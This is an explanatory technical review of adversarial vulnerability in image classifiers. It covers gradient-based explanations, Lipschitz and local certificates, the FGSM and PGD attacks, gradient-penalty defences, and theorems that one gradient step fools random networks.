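# Gradient-Based Explanations of Adversarial Vulnerability and Certified Robustness

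## Input gradients, margins and robustness certificates

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered very slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. The altered image typically looks the same as the original to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* after finding such images for every network they studied. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

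One family of theories attributes adversarial vulnerability to gradients, arguing that the network's output changes too fast as the input changes. A separate line of work builds networks with a proof that no input change below a stated size alters the prediction. Both use the same few quantities.

### Scores, margins and perturbation balls

A classifier network computes a real-valued score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The function that maps inputs to scores is called the score function, and the margin is the highest score minus the second highest. With two classes, a single score s is enough. Its sign determines the predicted class, its absolute value is the margin, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where s = 0.

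A norm measures the size of a change to an input. The l2 norm is Euclidean length. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an l-infinity limit of 8/255 lets every pixel value in an image shift simultaneously by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The perturbation ball around an input contains every input within distance ε of it in the chosen norm.

### A linear classifier in numbers

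Take inputs with two coordinates and the score s(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂. At x = (2.5, 1) the score is 7.5 − 4 = 3.5, so the classifier picks the positive class with a margin of 3.5. The score gradient, taken with respect to the input, is (3, −4) everywhere because the function is linear. With many classes, the score gradient is the gradient of the difference between two class scores. How far must an attacker push the input to flip the prediction?

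Under an l2 limit, the score falls fastest when the attacker moves directly against the gradient. The gradient (3, −4) has l2 length 5, so the score falls by 5 per unit of distance and the boundary is 3.5/5 = 0.7 away, at (2.08, 1.56). Under an l-infinity limit, the attacker can change both coordinates by the full amount allowed. Lowering the first by t and raising the second by t reduces the score by 3t + 4t = 7t, so the boundary is 3.5/7 = 0.5 away, at (2, 1.5).

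That 7 is the l1 norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Each norm used to measure perturbations has a dual norm, which is used to measure gradients. The dual of lp is lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so l1 and l-infinity are dual to each other and l2 is its own dual. For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary is exactly the margin divided by the dual norm of the score gradient. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) state this formula for any number of classes in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*.

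Gradient size alone therefore does not determine robustness. Doubling both weights doubles the gradient and the margin but leaves the boundary where it was.

The l1 norm also shows why images are vulnerable to small perturbations. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that a linear score with n weights of average magnitude m shifts by εmn when every coordinate moves by ε in the worst direction. For a digit image with 784 pixels and weights averaging 0.1 in magnitude, a change of 0.1 per pixel moves the score by almost 8. In their experiment, a linear classifier told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, and shifting each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error to 99%.

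### The loss gradient and the first-order explanation

Training minimizes a loss, a number that is large when the network scores the correct class too low. The loss gradient is the gradient of this loss with respect to the input, and it can behave quite differently from the score gradient. For two classes, the usual loss (cross-entropy) is log(1 + e^(−s)) when the positive class is correct. Its gradient is the score gradient multiplied by −1/(1 + e^s). At s = 3.5, the factor's size is about 0.029, so in the example the l1 norm is 7 for the score gradient and about 0.2 for the loss gradient.

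Multiplying the whole score function by ten does not move the boundary, so the attacker needs exactly the same perturbation as before. But at s = 35, the factor that scales the loss gradient is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the gradient almost vanishes. A small loss gradient can therefore mean that the score changes slowly with the input, or only that the network is very confident.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, attribute adversarial examples to large gradients of the loss with respect to the input. To first order, a small perturbation changes the loss by the gradient times the perturbation, so the worst perturbation of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the gradient. This approximation is exact only for infinitely small perturbations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concede that higher-order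 terms could in principle dominate for real perturbations, but their experiments on image classifiers suggest that these terms do not.

### From a point to a ball

Unlike the slope of a linear score, a network's slope varies with the input, so we also need to know how steep the score gets elsewhere. The Lipschitz constant L of a score s is the largest rate at which s changes over the whole input space, or equivalently the smallest L such that |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs. For a differentiable score, L equals the largest dual norm of its gradient at any input. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest rate of change within a ball around a given input.

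The gradient at an input can be zero even when the decision boundary is close. For example, suppose a score s on the real line equals −1 below −0.1 and 1 above 0.1, and rises linearly between them with slope 10. Its Lipschitz constant is 10, and its decision boundary is at x = 0. At x = 1, the gradient is zero and stays zero throughout the ball of radius 0.9 around that input. The gradient is also zero at x = 0.15, but the boundary is only 0.15 away. The local Lipschitz constant over a ball of radius 0.15 distinguishes the two inputs, since it is 0 for the first and 10 for the second.

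### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that the prediction is constant within a stated distance of an input, called the certified radius. The simplest certificate divides the margin by the Lipschitz constant L. If a two-class score s can fall by at most L per unit of distance, it cannot reach zero before the input has moved a distance of s/L. With many classes, if L limits the l2 change in the whole list of scores per unit of distance, the top score can fall while the second-highest rises, so the radius shrinks to the margin divided by √2·L. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove the corresponding formula for every lp norm in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*.

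This certificate is safe but can be very pessimistic. On the line above, it gives the input at x = 1 a radius of 1/10 = 0.1, although the boundary is 1 unit away. Hein and Andriushchenko get a tighter certificate by bounding the gradient locally. They take a ball of radius R around the input and let G be the largest dual norm of the score gradient inside it. Moving in a straight line from the input to any point in the ball changes the score difference by the gradient accumulated along the path, which is at most G times the path's length. So the prediction cannot change within a distance of margin/G, or within R if that is smaller, because G does not bound the gradient outside the ball. They then choose the R that gives the largest certified radius. For the input at x = 1, R = 0.9 gives a certified radius of 0.9. In their experiments, the local bounds on the slope were up to eight times smaller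 than the global ones.

Either way, the certified radius is a lower limit on the true distance to the nearest change of prediction, so a small radius does not prove that an adversarial example is nearby. Szegedy and colleagues bounded the slope of each layer of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, and the product of their eight bounds is nearly 800,000. They noted that large bounds do not show that adversarial examples exist, although small ones would have ruled them out.

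Robustness depends on the margin relative to the slope. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows this on a single photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. An ordinary network, a ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 on the photograph and lost all of it within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 certified a radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph, which by the √2 formula implies a margin of only about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

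A certificate can hold for a wrong prediction. If a network confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake throughout the ball. Brau and colleagues observe that certifying correctness would require the true label at the time of use, which no current method has. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius.

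### Why a failed attack is not a certificate

An attack searches the perturbation ball for an adversarial example. If it finds one, the model is not robust at that input, but a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example in the ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that one "can never be certain" that an attack has found the worst case. An attack gives a lower bound on the highest loss in the ball, while a certificate gives an upper bound. Accuracy under attack is therefore never below certified accuracy on the same inputs, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

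Attacks can also fail because of numerical rounding. Most attacks follow the loss gradient, and in a very confident network that gradient can be so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) documents this in networks trained on voting data. The failed attacks made those networks look more robust than they were, and a modified loss avoided the problem.

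Adversarial training is the standard defence that comes without a proof of robustness. It runs an attack on each training example and trains the network on the altered version. Mądry and colleagues describe it as a min-max problem, in which an inner search looks for the perturbation with the highest loss in the ball and an outer search adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

The resulting networks resist attack fairly well, but their robustness is very hard to prove. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) tested networks on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. An adversarially trained network kept 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used battery of attacks. De Palma then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove robustness, for up to 600 seconds per image on the first 500 test images, and it certified none of them. A second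 network with the same architecture, trained with certification in mind, kept 36.80% accuracy under attack and reached 35.8% certified accuracy on those 500 images. The first network's true robust accuracy could therefore lie almost anywhere below 41.62%, while the second network's two figures are only about one percentage point apart.

More computing time is unlikely to make the first network certifiable soon. On similar networks, Melis and colleagues' verifier failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten images within a 1,000-second limit. Exact verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units (units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise), so the worst-case running time of known methods grows exponentially with network size.

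Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network may be hard to fool even when there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier can be certified exactly with one division, but if its margins are small, the certified radii are tiny and the classifier is fragile.

### Three ways to build a certified network

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists three main families of certified networks: Lipschitz networks, relaxation-based methods and randomized smoothing. A Lipschitz network is built from layers that keep the slope of its scores below a known limit everywhere. Relaxation-based methods compute an outer bound on the network's possible outputs over the perturbation ball, and certify the input if the correct class has the highest score even in the worst case within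 that bound. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, takes a vote among the predictions, and derives a certified radius from how lopsided the vote is.

Lipschitz networks limit the slope over the whole input space. Brau and colleagues show that randomized smoothing does too, once the vote shares are suitably rescaled. Relaxation-based methods bound the outputs only inside each ball, which is all a certificate requires. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that deep networks, unlike shallow linear models, can be constant near their training points and still give different outputs at different ones. Hein and Andriushchenko describe an ideal robust classifier as close to constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. A network could be flat in every ball around its data, with a valid certificate for each, and still have very large gradients between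 classes. The first-order explanation considers the slope at a point, while a certificate covers a whole ball, so it is unclear whether the explanation accounts for such a network.

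## Gradient size in ordinary image classifiers

A linear classifier with many inputs is easy to fool because small changes to every coordinate add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks have the same weakness, whereas earlier speculation had attributed their vulnerability to extreme nonlinearity. Networks train most easily when their units behave almost linearly, so designers choose units that do. A ReLU unit is exactly linear on each side of zero, and people who train networks with S-shaped sigmoid units try to keep them on the nearly straight part of the curve. If a network is close to linear around an image, the perturbation that is worst for a linear model should also damage the network.

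This reasoning leads to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes very little computation. It computes the loss gradient once, at the original image, and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. No attack under the same l-infinity limit can do better against a linear score. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a shallow softmax classifier, which is linear up to its last step, to 99.9%. It raised the error rate of a maxout network, a deep network with piecewise linear units, to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. These results suggest that the gradient does not change completely between the original image and the altered one, because an attack that uses the gradient at a single point would usually fail if it did.

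Random noise is a poor substitute for FGSM perturbations because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. A maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on randomly perturbed digits still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. Training on FGSM examples instead reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

The linear view also explains why an adversarial image made for one network often fools others. If all of them resemble the linear classifier for the same data, a perturbation in the same direction should fool them all. Goodfellow and colleagues tested two simpler classifiers on images that fooled the maxout network. When the softmax classifier was also fooled, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for an RBF network, whose units respond only near a stored point and are far from linear.

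*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. The straight path from an image to its FGSM version crossed many regions, typically more than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation.

Counting regions doesn't show how much the slope changes, though. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) shows that crossing a boundary switches one unit on or off, which changes the network's linear map by a rank-one matrix. Each change depends on only one direction in the input, and many of them could add up to a different slope or leave it much the same. The first-order explanation depends on how well the slope at the image predicts the damage done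 by a real attack.

### One neuron with many inputs

In Goodfellow and colleagues' formula, the effect of an attack grows in proportion to the number of inputs if the average weight stays the same size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that the average weight gets smaller as the number of inputs grows. Training starts from random weights, and practitioners make these smaller when a neuron has more inputs to keep the variance of its output about the same.

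A neuron connected to all d pixel values needs weights with a variance of 1/d to keep its output's variance constant, so a typical weight has size 1/√d. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by about ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and move the output by only about ε.

A 32×32 colour image has d = 3,072 values across its three colour channels, so √d is about 55. For a 256×256 image, √d is about 443, and the same change per pixel moves the output eight times as far. The output is about as large for both image sizes, so the margin does not grow to compensate.

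The growth rate is the same under an l2 limit. If the typical change per pixel stays fixed, the perturbation's l2 length grows as ε√d, while the weights' l2 length stays near 1. Weights that shrank like 1/d would remove the effect, but the signal would then fade from layer to layer, making deep networks impossible to train.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend this to deep ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional. Their theorem assumes that:

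- the weights have mean zero and a variance of 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron (a common starting point known as He initialization);
- weights in different layers are independent, and the weights on connections leading out of the same neuron are uncorrelated;
- each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights;
- every pixel reaches the output through the same pattern of paths, which is exact for fully connected networks and nearly so for convolutional ones.

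The proof expresses the gradient of a class score with respect to one pixel as a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU on it is active, and zero otherwise. When we square this sum and average over the random weights, the cross terms vanish. Each neuron on a path then contributes a factor of 2/n for the weight and 1/2 for the ReLU, which multiply to 1/n.

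Consider a random walk backwards from the output that picks one of the n incoming connections at each neuron with probability 1/n. The product of these factors along a path is the probability that the walk takes that path. Every walk ends at some pixel, so the probabilities sum to 1. The expected squared l2 norm of the gradient equals this sum, so it is 1 whatever the depth or width of the network. By symmetry, each of the d pixels contributes 1/d. A typical entry of the gradient therefore has size 1/√d, and the l1 norm grows as √d. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of such gradients, so its l1 norm also grows as √d.

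The theorem gives orders of magnitude for gradients before training. Proofs that an attack on a random network succeeds came later. The theorem's assumptions fail once the weights have adapted to data, and it leaves out residual connections, the shortcuts between layers that most modern image networks have.

Average pooling, in which a layer replaces neighbouring values with their mean, should shrink the gradients. Networks with average pooling were more robust after training on CIFAR-10, but their gradients were about ten times larger than the theory predicted, which shows how far training can depart from the starting point.

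### Two ways to shrink the gradient

To test the theory on trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues needed networks whose gradients differed in size. One way to get them is to train with a gradient penalty, which adds a multiple of the loss gradient's norm to the training loss. Drucker and LeCun introduced the l2 version in 1991 to help networks generalize. Another way is adversarial augmentation, which trains on the average of the loss on the clean image and the loss on the same image after a one-step attack.

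To first order, adversarial training and gradient penalties are the same method. A one-step attack of size ε raises the loss from L(x) to about L(x) + ε‖∇L‖, where ‖∇L‖ is the dual norm of the loss gradient. Averaging the clean and attacked losses therefore adds a gradient penalty of about (ε/2)‖∇L‖ to the original loss. Training on FGSM examples corresponds to an l1 penalty, and training on l2 attacks corresponds to an l2 penalty.

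This holds only if ε is small enough. At (2.5, 1), the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ from the earlier example has a margin of 3.5 and a gradient with l1 norm 7. The first-order estimate of the rise in loss is about 0.205ε.

| ε | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 (prediction flips) | 0.10 | 0.66 |

The score is exactly linear here, so all of the error comes from the curvature of the loss. By the time the attack succeeds, the estimate is too low by a factor of more than six. A gradient penalty and one-step adversarial training can therefore start to differ well before the network itself stops being linear.

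### One curve for many networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many copies of one network on CIFAR-10. The network had six convolutional layers with ReLU units and 64 channels each, followed by a linear layer. The copies differed in the method used to limit their gradients during training and in how strongly it was applied. The methods included l1 and l2 gradient penalties, one-step adversarial augmentation and multi-step adversarial training. The multi-step version used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several small gradient steps (seven here) and moves back into the perturbation ball whenever a step leaves it. Some copies were trained with the cross-Lipschitz penalty of Hein and Andriushchenko, which penalizes differences between the score gradients of all pairs of classes.

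Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also used PGD to attack the trained networks, with an l-infinity limit of 0.5% of the pixel range, slightly more than one of the 255 brightness steps. They plotted the share of images whose prediction changed against the mean norm of the loss gradient. Networks trained with different methods fell on nearly the same curve.

They repeated the test on ten networks trained with an l1 penalty, using one-step attacks, l2 attacks and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. The level of vulnerability depended on the attack, but it always rose almost linearly with the gradient norm.

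Networks trained with PGD had no better balance of accuracy and vulnerability than networks trained with a simple gradient penalty, even though PGD's multi-step attacks could have exploited curvature that the penalty ignores. This is the best evidence for the first-order explanation.

The cross-Lipschitz penalty gave clearly worse results at high strengths. It weights all pairs of classes equally, whereas the loss gradient includes only pairs of the correct class and a wrong class, each weighted by the probability the network gives the wrong class. A loss-gradient penalty therefore acts mainly where the network is close to a mistake.

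If two networks have equally steep scores, the one with larger margins has the smaller loss gradient and is also harder to fool. Because of this weighting, the mean loss gradient contains some information about margins, which may be partly why it predicts vulnerability so well.

Each point on the curve is an average over test images, so the curve relates a network's mean gradient size to how many images an attack succeeds on, but not to which ones. The vulnerability figures count successful attacks, so they are lower bounds on the true vulnerability. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did not compute certificates for any of these networks. They also used an attack size of about a sixth of the 8/255 that is common on CIFAR-10.

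### Larger images

To test the √d prediction after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained a separate network for each combination of image size and PGD training strength. All the networks had eight convolutional layers and the same number of parameters, and their filters were spread out to cover the same part of the picture at every size. This time the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range, a fifth of one brightness step, which is too little for an ordinary 8-bit image file to record.

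With little or no PGD training, the mean l1 norm of the loss gradient on test images grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Accuracy on clean images was the same at every image size. Stronger PGD training reduced the gradient growth until it disappeared, at about the point where accuracy began to fall. PGD training gave the same balance of accuracy and vulnerability at every size, as if it had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels.

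For photographs with real detail, however, PGD training gave a better balance at 256 pixels than on shrunken copies. This result came from 12 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Reducing resolution is therefore no substitute for robust training.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on real images in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank seed photographs, food photographs and AI-generated images to between 64 and 400 pixels a side, and trained 192 networks with and without defences. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Even for the most robust network at each image size, this figure fell from the smallest size to the largest, by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and more than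 20 on AI-generated images.

Under the √d argument, the change per pixel needed to fool a network shrinks as 1/√d, so its square should fall 39-fold as images grow from 64 to 400 pixels per side. Among the undefended networks on the food photographs and AI-generated images, the measured drop in the square ranged from about 6.5-fold to about 130-fold. On the food photographs alone, it ranged from 6.5-fold to 28-fold depending on the architecture. Larger images make networks easier to fool, but the rate varies widely. The theorem also does not cover these networks, because they started from pretrained weights and some, such as ResNet-50, have residual connections.

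Researchers still dispute the cause of the effect. Some theorists blame the data, arguing that in high-dimensional spaces most points of a class must lie close to its boundary. Their proofs assume that each class is spread fairly evenly over the space. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues objected that images do not satisfy this assumption. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues have since confirmed this objection, finding that each class occupies a share of the space that shrinks at least exponentially as the resolution rises. With realistic numbers, one of the best-known bounds on the probability of an adversarial example is negative and therefore uninformative.

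This objection does not apply to another explanation based on the data. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) attributes vulnerability to the gap between the number of pixels and the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of ways real images vary. In its experiment, networks that distinguished dogs from churches became more vulnerable as the images grew from 64 to 320 pixels a side, while the intrinsic dimension stayed almost constant. The results on enlarged CIFAR-10 images do not distinguish this explanation from the √d argument, because copying pixels also widens the gap. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the architecture is responsible.

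### Gradient penalties as a defence

If large gradients cause adversarial examples, penalizing them should make networks more robust. For years this worked only on small datasets or against weak attacks, and researchers had reason to doubt even these successes because some defences had only hidden the gradient from attackers.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, reduced the computation needed for the gradient penalty enough to use it on large networks. Computing the penalty exactly requires differentiating the gradient during training. They instead take a small step along the gradient, divide the change in loss by the step length, and penalize the square of the result. To rule out hidden gradients, they attacked each image in four ways, including one that uses no gradients, and kept the result of the most successful attack.

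On CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 2/255, the penalized network had an error rate of 18.47% under attack, compared with 16.80% for a network adversarially trained at that radius. At 8/255 the gap was wider: 58.69% for the penalized network and 46.02% for a network adversarially trained at 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 took more than twice as long to train as the penalized one and made more errors on clean images (16.33% compared with 9.02%). On ImageNet, where an image counted as correct if its true class was among the network's top five, the penalty reduced the error rate under attack from 90.21% to 52.79% at 2/255, but the rate was still 95.93% at 8/255.

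*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) has the strongest results so far on ImageNet. The researchers applied an l1 penalty, computed only on clean images, to a Swin Transformer, a modern image network. The table gives accuracy in percent on clean images and under AutoAttack at three l-infinity radii.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
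|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial (3-step PGD) | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The penalized network was trained without attacked images, yet it reached 92% of the adversarially trained network's accuracy at 4/255 with about 63% of the computation. A smaller network on CIFAR-10 gave a similar result at 8/255, where accuracy was 39.60% with the penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training.

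Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute earlier failures of gradient penalties to the ReLU. In a ReLU network, the gradient of the scores is constant within each linear region and jumps at the boundaries, so its derivative is of little use for reducing it during training. When they applied the same penalty to a ResNet-50 with ReLU units, accuracy was 16.94% on clean images and 6.82% under attack. With GeLU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU, the figures were 60.34% and 30.00%. Adversarial training gave similar accuracy under attack with both units, 31.60% for ReLU and 32.64% for GeLU. A gradient penalty may therefore fail because of a problem with the training, so its failure is weak evidence against the first-order explanation.

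The size of the gradient may not be the only property that matters. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a network to align the gradients of its class scores with the edges in the image, without directly penalizing their size. It kept 35.02% accuracy at 4/255. The alignment may also have reduced the size of the gradients, which makes the result hard to interpret.

*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalizes the l2 norm of the steepest class score's gradient, without involving the loss. This improved both accuracy and robustness on the medium-sized image sets CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Johnson and Rim penalize the network's response along a few sensitive directions, which they identify from the pattern of active ReLU units without computing input gradients. On MNIST, this matched 40-step adversarial training for perturbations of up to 1.2% of the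 image's l2 length, and 3-step training up to 2%. At larger perturbations it fell behind. Johnson and Rim attribute this to the network leaving the region where their linear description holds.

### Equal gradients, unequal robustness

Several of these defences do well at small radii but less well at larger ones, because vulnerability does not depend only on the mean gradient at the input. On clean ImageNet images, the loss gradients of the two robust Swin Transformers had the same mean l2 norm, 0.31, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network. Yet their robustness at 4/255 differed by 4.5 percentage points.

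Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the gradient grew in both networks on the way from clean images towards attacked ones, but faster in the network trained with a gradient penalty. They suggest that this network may have overfitted to the clean images, since the penalty applied only to those. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had noticed something similar on their enlarged CIFAR-10 images, where even for tiny attacks the gradient at the image was on average only half as large as the gradient around it.

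Gradient penalties and one-step adversarial training are also no longer equivalent when the steps are larger. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer on FGSM examples at 4/255, it suddenly lost robustness after epoch 43. By epoch 57 it still had 52% accuracy against FGSM, but only 9.78% against a 100-step PGD attack. Training with the gradient penalty did not cause this collapse.

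Finlay and Oberman give a condition that covers both the gradient and its changes. Let m be the margin at an image, g the gradient of the margin there, and ω(ε) the largest error that a linear approximation of the margin can make within a distance of ε. No perturbation of size ε or less can change a correct prediction if

m − ω(ε) ≥ ε‖g‖,

where ‖g‖ is again the dual norm. For a linear score ω is zero, and the condition reduces to the exact formula, margin divided by gradient norm. For a deep network, the score must also stay close to linear throughout the ball.

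This condition would be a certificate if there were a proven bound on ω. But ω is too hard to compute except in the simplest networks, so Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling. For their penalized CIFAR-10 network, the estimate implied an error rate of at most 55.30% at 8/255, but attacks produced an error rate of 58.69%.

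## Proofs that one gradient step fools random networks

Under Finlay and Oberman's condition, a network that is close to linear around an input must be robust there. Theorems published since 2020 cover the opposite case, in which a network must have adversarial examples because its score is small, steep and close to linear. They apply to networks with random weights, which every network has before training. The theorems hold with high probability, meaning for all but a small share of the possible weights, with perturbations measured in the l2 norm.

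The simplest case is a linear score with random weights, like the single neuron in the previous section. Its gradient has an l2 length of about 1, but the score is typically only about ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the l2 length of the input and d is the number of input values. The decision boundary is therefore about ‖x‖/√d away, which is 1.8% of the input's length for a 32×32 colour image and 0.23% for a 256×256 one. The theorems show that many random nonlinear networks are just as easy to fool.

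### The argument in three parts

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, give a short version of the argument behind most of these proofs. They take a two-class score and two positive constants, a and C, which depend on the architecture but not on the size of the image. For any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, they prove that three statements hold with high probability:

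- The score at the input is at most a in absolute value.
- The score gradient at the input has length at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient never differs from its value at the input by more than C/3.

Suppose the score is positive and an attacker moves against the gradient, correcting course continuously as the gradient changes. This procedure is called gradient flow, and gradient descent approximates it with small steps. After a path of length 2a/C, the attacker is still inside the ball where the third statement applies. The gradient along the whole path has length at least C − C/3 = 2C/3, so the score falls by at least

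(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3.

The output starts at most at a, so it ends at most at −a/3, which flips the prediction. A single straight step of length 2a/C against the initial gradient also works, because the slope along that line is at least 2C/3 too.

If a = 1 and C = 0.5, for example, the attacker needs to move the image a distance of at most 4, whatever its size. If pixel values are about 1 in magnitude, that distance is 7% of the image's Euclidean length for a 32×32 colour image and 0.9% for a 256×256 one.

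The first two statements are easier to prove. The score is a sum of many random terms that mostly cancel, and the gradient has a length of about 1 at initialization, as in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' calculation. Showing that the gradient stays nearly the same is harder. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, explain why it does when the activation function is smooth. A step of length 1 changes the input to a typical neuron by only about 1/√d, so no neuron's slope changes much. They find that the gradient changes by at most about r/√d over a distance r, ignoring logarithmic factors. This change is negligible until r approaches √d, which is the length of the input in their set-up, and the boundary is much closer than that.

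### What a certificate rules out

Suppose the input has a certificate of radius 2a/C. The prediction cannot change within that distance, so at least one of the three statements is false.

One possibility is that the score is larger than a. For example, the linear score 3x₁ − 4x₂ from earlier has a constant gradient of length 5. At (2.5, 1) the score is 3.5, so the boundary is 0.7 away. With C = 5 and a = 1.5, the certificate radius 2a/C is 0.6, which is valid because it is less than 0.7. The score is far above a, and the classifier is robust at this input because its score is large relative to its slope.

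The gradient may also be shorter than C, as it is on the flat parts of the one-dimensional score in the first section. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, describe a random network with the same property. Its neurons output zero until their input exceeds 1. If the network's input is much shorter than √d, the neurons receive values far below 1 and all output zero, so a small perturbation does not change the network's output.

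The gradient can also be large at the input and then change direction. For example, the score s(x) = 1 + 0.1 sin(100x) on the real line has value 1 and slope 10 at x = 0, so a linear extrapolation puts the boundary 0.1 away. But the slope reaches −10 by x = 0.032, and the score never falls below 0.9, so a certificate of any radius is valid.

A certificate requires one of these failures, but a failure does not guarantee robustness. Bubeck and colleagues point out that some adversarially trained networks resist one-step attacks but not multi-step ones. The Swin Transformer trained on FGSM examples was one such network.

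For a particular network and input, we can make the first two statements true by setting a to the margin and C to the length of the score gradient. If the certified radius is at least twice the margin divided by the gradient length, the gradient must change by more than a third of its length somewhere within that distance. If the certified radius is less than the margin divided by the gradient length, the certificate is compatible with a linear score.

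### From shrinking layers to convolutional networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. It requires every layer to be much narrower than the one before. Their proof lets the gradient change direction and requires only that its length stay above a constant throughout a ball, which is enough for an attacker who keeps following the gradient. The narrowing layers guarantee this minimum length because each weight matrix has so many more columns than rows that it can still produce an output in any direction after the ReLUs have switched off most of its inputs.

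The theorem holds for any input distribution, so it explains adversarial examples by properties of the network rather than the data. Daniely and Schacham find this case more interesting because people solve the same tasks without being fooled, which means a robust classifier must exist.

They also tried trained networks, with two to eight layers, that classified MNIST digits as even or odd. They scaled the images so that ‖x‖/√d was 1, and for most of the 1,000 images they attacked, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. The theorem does not cover these networks, but the distances match what it predicts.

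Bubeck and colleagues showed that a single gradient step is enough to fool wide, random two-layer networks. For ReLU networks, they could replace the gradient with one direction that does not depend on the input. This offers an explanation for universal perturbations, which fool a network on many images.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers, but its guarantee weakens quickly with depth. Each extra layer doubles the upper bound on the score and halves the lower bound on the gradient, so the distance within which the proof guarantees an adversarial example grows fourfold. Ten hidden layers multiply that distance by about a million, whereas √d is only 443 for a 256×256 colour image. The theorem therefore describes what happens as inputs grow while the depth stays fixed, and gives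 no useful number for a deep network on ordinary photographs.

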